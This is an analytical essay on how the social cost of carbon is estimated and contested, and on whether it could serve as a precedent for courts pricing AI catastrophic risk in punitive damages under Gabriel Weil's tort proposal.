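# The social cost of carbon as a precedent for pricing AI catastrophic risk in damages awards

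## What the social cost of carbon is and why it is compared with AI catastrophe

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. It adds up all the future harm from that tonne and discounts it to a present value, so later losses count for less. US federal agencies have used SCC estimates since 2008, mainly to measure the benefits of regulations that cut emissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) also lists oil and gas leasing decisions and state rulemaking among their uses. President Trump withdrew the official figures in January 2025, one of several reversals in their history.

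In principle, the social cost of carbon (SCC) covers every effect of a warmer climate, good or bad. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) lists effects on farm output, health, flooded property, conflict, migration and ecosystem services, among others. In practice, the models omit many effects. EPA's leave out most consequences of changing rainfall, damage from extreme weather and the crossing of climate tipping points. Each omitted effect counts as zero in the total, so EPA thought its numbers were probably too low. The SCC prices the damage from one more tonne of emissions and does not directly measure the cost of climate change as a whole. It also differs from the cost of cutting emissions, which depends on technology rather than damage.

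Agencies use the SCC to put a dollar value on the emissions a regulation would prevent. Suppose a new engine standard would prevent a million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. The *Technical Support Document* (2021) of the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases, the federal body that set common figures for all agencies, put the SCC at $51 a tonne for emissions in 2020, which would make the standard's climate benefit $51 million. EPA's 2023 report put it at $190 a tonne for the same year's emissions, which would make the benefit $190 million. (Both figures are in 2020 dollars. The gap comes partly from newer models and partly from the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce future losses, which was 3 per cent for the lower figure and 2 per cent for the higher.) If the standard costs industry $100 million and has no other benefits, its costs exceed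 its benefits at $51 a tonne but not at $190. Under Executive Order 12866, agencies may adopt a regulation only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs, so the choice of SCC can affect whether a regulation is adopted.

### Damages, and the harm they cannot reach

The proposal to price AI risk comes from tort law. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as careless driving or the sale of a defective product, and the person it injures can sue for money. Compensatory damages cover the harm the plaintiff actually suffered, including medical bills, lost wages and pain. Punitive damages are an additional sum that a court awards to punish the defendant or deter others. Economists are interested in both because a company has more reason to take care if it expects to pay for the injuries it causes to outsiders.

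When a harm is uncertain, the company should weigh the expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a conversation with Daniel Filan, the law professor Gabriel Weil uses the example of a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected harm is 100 deaths. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million (the "value of a statistical life", which they derive from what people pay to reduce small risks), so the expected harm is about $1 billion.

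The threat of compensatory damages would make the company take that $1 billion into account only if it would have to pay in full in the one case out of 10,000 where the million people die, and it would not. A million deaths at $10 million each is $10 trillion, while liability insurance, as Weil told Filan, tends to top out at around $10 billion. Tort awards for a death are somewhat lower than the regulators' figure, but they would have to be a thousand times lower for that insurance to cover the total. The company would go bankrupt with nearly all the damages unpaid. Weil calls a risk uninsurable when the harm would be too large for any defendant or insurer to pay for, or when, after a still worse disaster, no working court would be left to order payment.

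Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once the potential harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it becomes. A system that might kill ten million people exposes its maker to the same loss as one that might kill one million. How much this matters depends on what kind of harm one expects from AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil holds that most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible, including human extinction. That is a judgement about AI, not law, and a reader who expects mostly ordinary harm will think ordinary damages nearly adequate.

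*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) proposes charging for uninsurable risks before they come true. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that its maker can pay for, in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to the compensation. It would base the punitive damages on the expected harm of the catastrophe that did not happen.

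Existing doctrine does not allow this in most cases, since punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness. Weil wants courts or legislatures to change that doctrine. He was still arguing for this in February 2026, when a talk notice from Harvard College (2026) listed the idea alongside strict liability (liability without proof of fault) and compulsory insurance.

A court that adopted the scheme would need a dollar figure for a disaster that has not occurred and may never occur. The SCC is an obvious precedent to consider because it also prices harm that lies mostly in the future and includes some unlikely and very bad outcomes. Weil brings up the SCC to contrast carbon with AI. He argues that a tax suits carbon because one tonne's contribution to climate risk is relatively transparent, while tracing a particular climate harm to a particular emission is extremely difficult. Liability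 suits AI better than a tax does, because AI harms will probably be traceable to an identifiable system and company, but it is hard to say how much risk a given decision by a developer adds.

This is a persuasive argument for suing over harm that has happened. It supports the punitive part of the scheme less well, because punitive damages require much the same estimate that Weil considers too obscure to base a tax on. He grants that making the estimate is a "formidable epistemic challenge", but replies that everyone who tries to reduce AI risk, whether by regulation, subsidy or philanthropy, already relies on one, if only tacitly. That is true, but punitive damages would use the estimate to take money from a named defendant, which a grant programme does not do.

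### Reviewing a rule and fixing an award

That difference runs through the whole comparison, because American courts meet numbers of this kind in two quite separate settings.

In one, somebody with an interest in an agency's decision sues the agency, and a judge examines the agency's explanation. The judge usually applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, a deferential test of whether the agency reasoned adequately, not whether it was right. Two agencies could choose different prices per tonne and both pass if they explained their choices properly. If the explanation falls short, the court ordinarily sends the decision back for more work and does not supply a number of its own.

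One example is the 2008 ruling that brought the SCC into regular federal use. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit was reviewing a fuel economy rule for which the Department of Transportation had put no dollar value on cuts in carbon dioxide. The judges accepted that the record showed a range of values, but held that the right one was "certainly not zero" and returned the rule to the department. They did not need to decide whether the figure should have been $5 or $50. *High Country Conservation Advocates v. U.S. Forest Service*, which the Environmental Law Institute uses to introduce the SCC, was a challenge to the approval of coal exploration on federal land. It also concerned the quality of an agency's analysis. In neither case would anyone have had to pay the price per tonne.

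In the other setting, a plaintiff sues for money and the court must decide how much to award. The plaintiff usually has to prove facts by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that they are more likely true than not. Many states require stronger proof, "clear and convincing evidence", before a jury may award punitive damages. The judge decides questions of law, including whether punitive damages are available, and the jury decides the facts, including the amount of damages. Weil expects rival experts to testify about how large the risk was and the jury to choose between their estimates or settle on a figure in between, with the judge intervening only if no reasonable jury could have reached the result.

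A jury could find it more likely than not that a company took at least a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. The more-likely-than-not standard would apply to the size of that chance, so the plaintiff would not have to prove that the catastrophe itself was likely. Whether anyone could produce good evidence for such a finding is a harder question.

The agency can also leave the uncertainty unresolved, whereas a jury must settle on a single amount for the company to pay. For emissions in 2020, the Interagency Working Group published four values, from $14 to $152 a tonne, and stressed the importance of considering all four. At those values, the engine standard that avoids a million tonnes is worth between $14 million and $152 million. If the standard costs $5 million, its benefits exceed its cost at all four values, so the agency does not have to choose one.

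The SCC developed as a tool for regulators, whose reasoning judges then reviewed, whereas damages for AI risk would be decided in lawsuits. When a court upholds a rule that relies on the SCC, it finds that the agency's use of the figure was reasonable, not that the figure is correct, let alone that a plaintiff could collect it.

### Whether any US court has awarded damages at the SCC

No American court appears to have used the social cost of carbon to calculate damages. If courts had, the gap between the settings would matter less. The evidence is that searches have found no such award, rather than that a court has rejected the method. The most systematic search is in Leucci's *Climate Change?*, a study of how plaintiffs calculate their losses in climate lawsuits. She searched 1,532 US cases in the litigation database of Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. The term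 "compensation" brought up 14 cases and "money damages" 29. She found a variety of methods, none of which seemed to her to reflect the state of the art in climate economics. A keyword search can miss relevant cases, and new suits have been filed since. But her later post for Columbia Law School, also called *Climate Change?* (2026), gives much the same picture. US plaintiffs claim mostly for the cost of adapting to climate change, then for lost property value and lost productivity. The courts she reports as awarding damages by the tonne are in Brazil.

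American plaintiffs have good reason to count this way. A city that sues an oil company wants the price of its own sea wall, or the property tax it will no longer collect. The SCC in its usual form adds up the losses that one tonne causes across the whole world, most of which fall on people who are not parties to the suit. *Taxes v. Torts* (Pals 2021) lists the absence of international harms among the differences between climate litigation and a carbon tax. A compensatory award also has to cover one plaintiff's loss from a great many tonnes, so the SCC can't simply be used in its place.

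Courts have also had little occasion to calculate anything in the large climate suits. Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018, and the case had still not reached trial when the Supreme Court heard argument on 5 October 2026 over whether federal law bars it, according to *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026). Dozens of similar suits depend on the answer. A California judge has paused that state's cases until the Court rules, which *California judge pauses climate lawsuits against oil and gas industry* (Clark and von Kaenel, 2026) expected to happen in 2027. Honolulu's suit has got as far as pre-trial discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties, according to the Center for Climate Integrity's *Judges reject Big Oil's attempts to pause climate accountability cases*. State judges in Maryland, Pennsylvania and South Carolina dismissed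 several other suits in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Plaintiffs Push New Cases Forward Despite Year of Losses* (2026). Multnomah County in Oregon wants a fund of $51.55 billion, the largest request so far according to the Buckeye Institute's *Climate Change as Public Nuisance* (2026), a report hostile to the suits.

Scholars have gone further than the courts. The legal scholar Jonathan Zasloff proposed that a climate plaintiff's damages should equal a carbon tax on the defendant's total emissions. *Damages, Injunctions, and Climate Justice* disputes this and favours court orders to cut the emissions instead. A more recent paper from Stanford University researchers, *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon*, offers a framework for linking emissions from particular sources to damage in particular places. Its central result, as reported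 in Impakter's *The Social Cost of Carbon*, is that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1990 had done about $180 of damage worldwide by 2020 and will do another $1,840 by 2100. On those numbers, damages awarded in 2020 only for harm already done would have covered about a tenth of the total through 2100.

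## How the estimate is calculated

Nobody can observe the harm that one tonne of carbon dioxide does, so economists estimate it by simulating the future twice, once with some extra emissions and once without, and pricing the difference. The calculation has four steps.

1. Project the world's population, income and emissions, in recent work as far ahead as 2300.
2. Run a climate model on those emissions to get a path of temperatures, then run it again with extra carbon dioxide added in the first year.
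3. Turn each path of temperatures into yearly losses, using an equation or set of equations known as a damage function.
4. Subtract one set of losses from the other, discount each year's difference to the present and add up the results.

An integrated assessment model is a computer model that links these steps, from emissions to warming and from warming to economic losses. As a formula, the last step is:

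SCC = Σ (D′ₜ − Dₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Dₜ is the world's loss in year t without the extra tonne, D′ₜ is the loss with it, and r is the discount rate. The sum runs over every year from the emission to the end of the projection. One tonne is far too little to noticeably change a climate model's output, so modellers add a very large pulse and divide the result by the pulse's size in tonnes.

Suppose the pulse is a billion tonnes and, to keep the arithmetic short, losses occur in only three years. All the numbers in this table are invented.

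| Years from now | World loss without the pulse | World loss with the pulse | Extra loss per tonne | Present value at 3% | Present value at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 billion | $1,010 billion | $10 | $7.44 | $8.20 |
| 50 | $5,000 billion | $5,040 billion | $40 | $9.12 | $14.86 |
| 100 | $20,000 billion | $20,100 billion | $100 | $5.20 | $13.80 |

The social cost of carbon in this example is about $22 at a discount rate of 3 per cent and about $37 at 2 per cent. The loss in year 100 is ten times the loss in year 10, but at 3 per cent it adds less to the total than the year 10 loss does.

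A real calculation also has uncertain inputs. An important one is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Modellers run the calculation thousands of times, drawing random values for the uncertain inputs each time, and usually report the average result.

### DICE, FUND and PAGE

The Interagency Working Group based its 2010 figures on three models that academics had developed in the early 1990s. The models differed mainly in the third step.

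William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize for this work, built DICE (the Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy model). Its damage function is a single equation in which the share of world output lost grows with the square of the warming. According to *Climate Change, the Economy, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, a chapter of a sceptical review that the US Energy Department published in 2025, the equation needed only three parameters, originally chosen to produce a loss of 1.2 per cent at 3°C. Because the temperature is squared, 6°C of warming would cost four times as much as 3°C, and a further tenth of a degree does about three times as much damage at 3°C of warming as at 1°C. The price of a tonne emitted today therefore depends partly on how much everyone else emits later.

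Richard Tol's FUND (the Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution) began as a tool for studying international capital transfers in climate policy. It adds up separate estimates of costs and benefits for each sector and region, which takes many hundreds of parameters. FUND includes the benefits of extra carbon dioxide for crops, and it shows a net gain from a little warming in many regions. DICE rules out a net gain at any temperature. Chris Hope designed the third model, PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect), for European decision-makers. It uses broader categories of damage than FUND and treats many of its parameters as uncertain.

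To make the results comparable, the working group ran all three models with the same scenarios for population, income and emissions, the same assumptions about climate sensitivity, and the same discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 per cent. It then averaged the results across the models at each rate, which gave three of its four published values. The fourth, the 95th-percentile value at 3 per cent, represented unlikely but severe outcomes. The group left the damage functions as the models' developers had written them, so when it adopted newer versions of the models in 2013, any improvements to those functions had to come from the developers.

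The group averaged the models' results instead of choosing among them. This gave equal weight to a model in which mild warming could be beneficial and one in which it never could, although no test had shown that they deserved equal weight. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the process in 2014. According to EPA, the auditors found that the group had made decisions by consensus, relied on existing academic work and disclosed the limits of its figures. These findings reflect well on the group's procedure but do not establish whether the estimate was accurate.

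### The National Academies' advice and EPA's new method

In 2015 the working group asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on scientific questions, to review its methods. In their first report, in 2016, the Academies recommended against another quick update within the existing framework. In their final report, in January 2017, they set criteria for future updates and proposed a new framework with a separate module for each of the four steps. Specialists in each field could then improve their own part without waiting for Nordhaus, Tol or Hope to revise a whole model. The Academies also recommended carrying uncertainty through every step and using a discount rate suited to losses centuries away. President Trump disbanded the working group in March 2017.

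EPA eventually acted on it in the 2023 report that produced the $190 figure. For the first step, it used projections from Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, which assign probabilities to different paths of population, income and emissions. Earlier official figures had relied on scenarios chosen by judgement. The Salata Institute's *Public Comment on the DOE* (2025), a reply by a group of climate economists to the Energy Department's review, points out that the new income projections came from statistical analysis of past growth.

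For the second step, EPA replaced the old models' climate components with FaIR, a small model that reproduces the behaviour of much larger ones. This corrected an error in how older versions of DICE modelled the temperature response to a pulse of emissions. The economists cite work by Simon Dietz and colleagues showing that this response was inconsistent with the large climate models. Because the SCC is calculated from the effect of a pulse, the error directly affected the price.

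The third step changed most. EPA dropped DICE, FUND and PAGE and used three damage functions instead:

- The Data-driven Spatial Climate Impact Model, from a research group called the Climate Impact Lab, estimates damage sector by sector for areas smaller than countries.
- The Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE), from Resources for the Future, also works by sector, but country by country.
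- A meta-analysis by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner (2017) pools earlier studies into one relationship between temperature and global loss.

Deaths from heat show how the sectoral models work. Researchers first estimate how death rates have responded to temperature in the past, allowing for how people adapt to a hot climate. They apply that relationship to the temperatures that climate models project, count the additional deaths, and put a dollar value on them. Researchers can check each stage against data, at least for temperatures that people have already experienced. Newer research also changed the estimates for agriculture. FUND had estimated substantial net benefits from warming and extra carbon dioxide, whereas the two more recent lines of research that EPA drew on both found a net loss worldwide.

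In the fourth step, EPA let the discount rate vary with economic growth, starting from 2.5, 2 or 1.5 per cent, and accounted for risk aversion for the first time. Three damage functions and three starting rates gave nine sets of results. EPA averaged across the damage functions, as the working group had averaged across models, which gave $120, $190 and $340 respectively for a tonne emitted in 2020. The middle figure rises to $310 for a tonne emitted in 2050. GIVE's developers had published their own estimate of $185 the year before, so EPA's central result did not surprise people in the field.

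The economist Maureen Cropper, who had co-chaired the National Academies committee, was one of the outside experts who reviewed the report before publication. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), she called it a "huge advance" and credited it with adopting all of the committee's short-term recommendations and some of the longer-term ones. The modules still do not interact, so a drought that cuts both the water supply and electricity generation counts as two separate losses, if the model includes it at all. The Academies had left that problem to later research.

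### How far published estimates spread

EPA's figures are a small sample of the published estimates. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. For a tonne emitted in about 2020, the mean was $132 and the median $39. The middle 90 per cent of the distribution spanned two orders of magnitude. A minority of very high values pulls the mean far above the median, and the upper tail is heavy enough that statistical tests suggest an infinite variance. A few additional studies with extreme values could therefore change the mean considerably.

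They also found that discounting accounts for about a quarter of the variation they could explain, and that the choice of model, together with uncertainty about which model is right, accounts for nearly as much. Another 13 per cent depends on whether warming lowers output only in the year it occurs or slows economic growth. Losses of growth compound, so taking a tenth of a percentage point off annual growth leaves the economy about 9 per cent smaller after a century than it would otherwise have been. Some economists also give more weight to a dollar lost by a poor person than to one lost by a rich person, a choice that climate measurements cannot settle. On average this weighting more than doubles the SCC, because warming hurts poor countries most.

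Moore and colleagues then sent a survey to 176 study authors and got 48 complete answers. On average, these experts guessed that the published mean was $60 and gave $142 as their own best estimate. Most thought the literature leaves out too much, such as damage to natural systems that money cannot readily replace. The researchers used machine learning to reweight the published estimates towards the model features and discount rates that experts prefer. The reweighted mean was $283, with 90 per cent of the distribution between $32 and $874.

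The $283 estimate calls for some caution. It is twice what the experts gave when asked for a price directly, and a second reweighting method produced a mean of $633. Few published models combine all the features that experts want, so the method has to average over models with only some of them. Authors who answered a long survey may also differ from those who did not. Still, the direction of the adjustment is fairly clear, because more than four-fifths of respondents thought the estimates in the literature were too low and only 9 per cent thought they were too high.

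The largest recent estimates come from a different method, which measures the effect of temperature on the economy as a whole rather than sector by sector. Most such studies compare countries, testing whether India, for example, grew more slowly in a year when it was unusually hot. They remove the effects of anything that hit every country in the same year, such as an oil shock. They typically find that a permanent 1°C of warming lowers output by 1 to 3 per cent. Bilal and Känzig (2024) argue in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* that this procedure removes the effect it is meant to measure, because a hotter planet also affects every country at once. They used average global temperature instead, with one dataset covering 173 countries from 1960 and another covering 43 countries from 1860.

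They found that world output per person falls for several years after an unexpected 1°C rise in global temperature and is 14 per cent lower by the sixth year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 22 per cent. They calculate that permanent warming of 1°C would cut world output by more than 20 per cent, which gives a social cost of carbon (SCC) of over $1,200 a tonne, with an interval from $399 to $2,015. When they ran the same economic model on local temperatures, the SCC was $149 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. They attribute the difference to droughts, high winds and extreme rainfall, which depend on the state of the oceans and atmosphere worldwide and not just on one country's temperature. Four kinds of extreme weather account for about half of the effect they found.

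Bilal and Känzig's estimate of the social cost of carbon (SCC) has changed between drafts. In August 2024 it was $1,056 (Harvard Gazette, 2024). By November it was $1,367, with a loss of 12 per cent of output per degree of warming. The January 2026 revision raised the loss to more than 20 per cent per degree but lowered the SCC to about $1,200. The paper has since appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

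There are still reasons to doubt the result. The world has only one average temperature a year, so the shorter dataset has just 60 readings of the supposed cause of the damage, global temperature, no matter how many countries it covers. The result also implies that world output per person would be more than 20 per cent higher today if the planet had not warmed between 1960 and 2019. Bilal and Känzig reply that such a gradual loss would be hidden by ordinary economic fluctuations. They also report similar results for different periods, and when they exclude El Niño and volcanic eruptions.

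Owen and Schneider (2026) take a middle position in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*. They would treat the estimate as part of the range of uncertainty and keep local temperatures as the main basis for measuring risk, because a global average cannot show which regions or industries lose. Their employer, the EDHEC Climate Institute, offers a risk-mapping tool built on local temperatures. They also discuss another high estimate, a 2024 projection by Kotz and colleagues that 3°C of warming would cut world output by about a third. *Nature* retracted that paper after critics questioned its data and model and showed that an error affecting Uzbekistan had shifted the global result.

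Curtin and Burgess raise a more sweeping objection. They argue that past data on national output cannot be used to estimate the damage from climate change at all. Pielke (2026) explains their reasoning in *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics*. The effect of heat differs between countries and changes as they grow richer, so each country and year would need its own estimate, and there are too few data for that. When researchers assume a single relationship instead, a few unusual cases can heavily influence the result. In prominent studies, six or nine observations out of roughly 6,500, from events such as the Rwandan genocide or an oil boom in Oman, produce a quarter to a third of the estimated damage. In *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, Pielke adds that the $1,200 figure disappears when local temperatures replace the global average. That is correct, and Bilal and Känzig report it themselves,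 but they and Pielke disagree about which temperature is right to use.

This criticism weakens EPA's sectoral damage functions much less, since they trace particular losses to particular causes. Pielke himself prefers that approach in principle, whatever its faults. But in court, opposing experts could use the same paper to defend either $149 or $1,200 a tonne, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two figures.

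### The sceptics' case and the replies

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known academic critic of the models. He has argued since 2013 that their damage functions have no real foundation in theory or data. Modellers chose a convenient equation and parameters that gave plausible losses at 2 or 3°C, then applied the same equation to temperatures for which nobody had evidence. *Economic activity and climate change* (2022) places him with Nicholas Stern and others who warn that such models convey a "false sense of precision" because they include only what modellers can quantify. Pindyck still supported a carbon tax, but he objected to the claim that these models could be used to determine how high it should be.

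DICE largely supports his view. The original equation was set to produce a 1.2 per cent loss at 3°C. In the 2023 version, Nordhaus and Lint Barrage based the main loss, now 1.6 per cent, on a new survey of the literature. They then added 1 percentage point for climate tipping points and a "judgmental adjustment" of 0.5 percentage points for effects they had left out. The two additions make up nearly half of the 3.1 per cent total, and the judgmental adjustment alone makes up about a sixth.

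The criticism fits EPA's 2023 method less well, since researchers estimated most of its sectoral damages from data. It still applies, though, because records of past deaths and harvests are most informative about temperatures close to those people have already experienced, and any estimate for a much hotter world has to extrapolate from them. Macroeconomic estimates have the same weakness. Bilal and Känzig acknowledge that their estimates assume the link between temperature and output holds outside the range they observed, and that they capture adaptation only imperfectly.

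The Energy Department's review, published in July 2025, went further. The department had recruited a small group of climate sceptics, the Climate Working Group, to write it. In *Climate Change, the Economy, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, the group argues that the SCC is not an estimate in the way the inflation rate is, because no market records most of the damage. The group prefers to read each figure as an "if-then" statement: if these assumptions hold, a tonne costs so many dollars. The figure is then no evidence for the assumptions. On this view, EPA's figure rose about fivefold in ten years because the agency changed its assumptions, and the rise does not show whether the new ones are better.

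Kevin Dayaratna and colleagues (2023) ran FUND with the assumptions they preferred, a lower climate sensitivity and a 30 per cent larger benefit to crops from carbon dioxide. At a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, the median SCC for 2050 was $18.67, with a 24 per cent chance that the SCC was negative, meaning that an extra tonne of emissions would do net good. At 5 per cent, the median was $0.37 and the chance of a negative value was 49 per cent.

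The economists who replied through the Salata Institute accept that the SCC rests on assumptions, but say that every estimate of a cost or benefit does. They argue that assumptions should be judged by the evidence for them, and accuse the review of ignoring ten years of research that replaced guesses with measurements. They concede that Dayaratna's exercise is a useful test of how the result responds to climate sensitivity, but say the evidence does not support the low values it used. The economists seem to have the stronger argument. A figure near zero requires an old model, a low climate sensitivity and an enlarged crop benefit all at once, and there is little support for that combination. However, the "if-then" description is fair, and it applies to the high estimates too.

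Some of the other disputes have clearer answers. The review cites a study by Richard Newell and colleagues in which the estimated effect of warming on the world economy by 2100 ranges from a loss of 86 per cent to a gain of 388 per cent. The Salata Institute economists point out that this range comes from models in which temperature changes the growth rate of output. Models in the same study in which temperature changes the level of output give far narrower ranges. The review also warns that models with a high climate sensitivity project warming faster than is physically possible, which exaggerates the damage. Older models had this problem, but FaIR links the amount of warming to its speed.

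The argument over crops is harder for an outsider to judge. Ross McKitrick, a member of the Climate Working Group, found that half the carbon dioxide observations were missing from the database used in a 2017 study that EPA relied on. When he recovered as many as he could and reran the analysis, the projected losses in crop yields became gains. The economists answer that the 2017 study handled the gaps properly and that the two sets of results overlap for most crops, so they cannot really be distinguished with the data. They add that welfare depends on prices and trade as well as yields, and that EPA used a second, independent study that also found losses. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since McKitrick was reviewing a debate he had taken part in and the economists were defending a literature they had helped to write.

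Correcting a single input can turn an estimated gain into a loss. In 2023 Charles Taylor and Wolfram Schlenker used satellite data to estimate how much extra carbon dioxide helps American crops. Their estimate implied that climate change would raise corn yields by 3 per cent by 2100 in a low-emissions scenario, after accounting for the harm from heat. They later found that carbon dioxide varies more among the plants than the satellite readings suggest, so each additional unit must help less than they had thought. With that correction, the 3 per cent gain became a 33 per cent loss. The revision counts against a review that cited the earlier draft to claim that warming will benefit American farming. It also gives some support to sceptics' broader complaint that these results are sensitive to their inputs.

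According to the review, Britain and the European Union no longer use the SCC for policy appraisal. They instead use a price based on the cost of meeting their emissions targets. That price can work well for a government that has already set a target, but it would not suit a damages award because it measures the cost of cutting emissions, not the harm they cause.

On 30 January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts, William Young, ruled that the Energy Department had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act in producing the review, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). The act requires groups that advise the government to work in the open. *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026), from the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the plaintiffs, quotes Young's judgment rejecting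 the argument that the Climate Working Group had merely met to exchange facts. The Justice Department had stopped contesting the claim, and E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reported that Young gave the Energy Department two weeks to hand over the group's records. He did not rule on the group's economics, and he left the review in the public record.

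## How catastrophic outcomes enter the estimate

The Department of Energy's review (2025) concluded that potential tipping points do not justify major revisions to the SCC. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system starts to shift into a different state, such as one with a much smaller ice sheet and higher seas. The experts whom Moore and colleagues surveyed tended toward the opposite view, and named poor coverage of tipping points as one reason why published estimates are too low.

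A catastrophe adds to the SCC only to the extent that an extra tonne of emissions makes it more likely or more severe. If one tonne raised the chance of a $1,000 trillion disaster by one in 100 trillion, the disaster would add $10 to the SCC, before discounting.

The official figures have allowed for severe outcomes through a wide range of values for climate sensitivity, a catastrophe term in two of the three original models, and a separate high value published beside the averages. Academic studies have gone further by modelling individual tipping points.

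### A wide range for climate sensitivity

The working group, then named the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, produced figures in 2010. At the time, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, put climate sensitivity at about 3°C, with a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, and said it could not exclude substantially higher values. The working group had to turn that statement into a probability for every possible value.

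The group fitted four standard probability curves for climate sensitivity, each with a median of 3°C, two-thirds of the probability between 2 and 4.5°C, and none above 10°C. The curves were therefore very similar in the middle of the range, but they differed at the top. One gave a 5 per cent chance that sensitivity exceeded 5.2°C, while another gave the same chance that it exceeded 7.1°C. The group chose the curve that gave the most weight to high values, which came from work by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker. It was the only one of the four with a basis in physics, and it came closest to the upper values in earlier studies.

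Roe and Baker's reasoning explains why bad surprises are larger than good ones. Without any feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes darker ground, amplify this:

climate sensitivity = 1.2 / (1 − f)

Here f is the strength of the feedbacks. If f is 0.6, climate sensitivity is 3°C. If the true value of f is 0.4, sensitivity is 2°C, but if it is 0.8, sensitivity is 6°C. Underestimating f by 0.2 therefore changes the sensitivity by three times as much as overestimating it by 0.2.

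In the models, a high draw for climate sensitivity raises the temperature in every later year. Damage grows faster than temperature, so the hot runs raise the average SCC by more than the cool runs lower it. This method only varies the warming, so the damage function has to estimate the effects of a much hotter world by extrapolation. The method also leaves out feedbacks from ice sheets and living things, which take many centuries.

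Very high temperatures also arrive late, so discounting reduces their effect on the estimate. With a 3 per cent discount rate, about 55 per cent of the 2010 SCC in DICE came from damage in years when warming was still 3°C or less. With a 5 per cent rate, the share was about 80 per cent.

### A separate term for catastrophe

DICE, PAGE and FUND differed most in how they treated abrupt disasters. Nordhaus had surveyed experts in 1994 about the chance of a catastrophic loss. DICE multiplied that chance by the size of the loss and added the product to the damage function, so every run included a modest expected loss instead of a simulated catastrophe. PAGE simulated the event itself. Above a threshold temperature, the probability of a "discontinuity" rose with further warming, and the model drew the threshold, the rate of increase and the size of the loss at random. Most runs had no disaster.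 FUND had no catastrophe term, and Tol listed extreme climate scenarios among its "big unknowns".

The effect shows up in the spread of the results. These are the working group's figures for a tonne emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars, at a 3 per cent discount rate and under one of its five scenarios for growth and emissions:

| Model | Median | Average | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
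| DICE | $31.60 | $35.80 | $70.80 | $82.10 |
| PAGE | $16.50 | $39.50 | $142.40 | $327.40 |
| FUND | $0.90 | $8.20 | $39.70 | $90.30 |

DICE and PAGE produce nearly the same average estimate of the social cost of carbon, but their estimates are distributed very differently. The typical PAGE estimate per tonne is about half the typical DICE estimate, while the highest 1% of PAGE estimates are at least four times DICE's 99th percentile. A regulator who saw only the averages would think the models agree.

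The table also shows roughly how much the tail contributes to the average. In PAGE, 4 per cent of runs lie between $142.40 and $327.40 and 1 per cent lie above that, so the highest 5 per cent of runs must contribute at least $9 of the $39.50 average, or 23 per cent. The same calculation for DICE gives a minimum of 10 per cent. FUND has no catastrophe term, but it had the largest variance of the three models at this discount rate because a few combinations of parameters produced enormous values. Across all the models and discount rates, single runs ranged from minus $5,192 to $66,116 a tonne.

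Nobody had a good basis for the probabilities of catastrophe used in the models. At 2.5°C of warming, DICE assumed a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe, while PAGE assumed a chance near zero. The working group said it could not evaluate how well any of the models accounted for catastrophe.

### The 95th-percentile value

The working group's fourth published figure was meant to make up for some of this. For each discount rate, the group pooled 10,000 results from each model under each of the five scenarios, 150,000 in all. It published the average at each rate and, as the fourth figure, the 95th percentile at 3 per cent, which 95 per cent of the results at that rate fell below. At that rate, the average for a tonne emitted in 2010 was $21 and the 95th percentile was $65. For a tonne emitted in 2050, they were $45 and $136.

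The working group included a high SCC figure mainly because of risk aversion. Many people would pay more to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million than to avoid a certain loss of $1,000, although the expected loss is the same. An average does not reflect that preference. Under federal guidance, agencies were generally to assume that society has no such preference. The working group left open whether the SCC should be an exception and instead published the high figure for agencies to consider alongside the others.

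The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon (2015) repeated the definition in that year's update. The $152 at the top of the 2021 range was the same statistic, and it was again about three times the central value. An administrative law judge in Minnesota had to consider whether such a value belonged in the state's carbon price.

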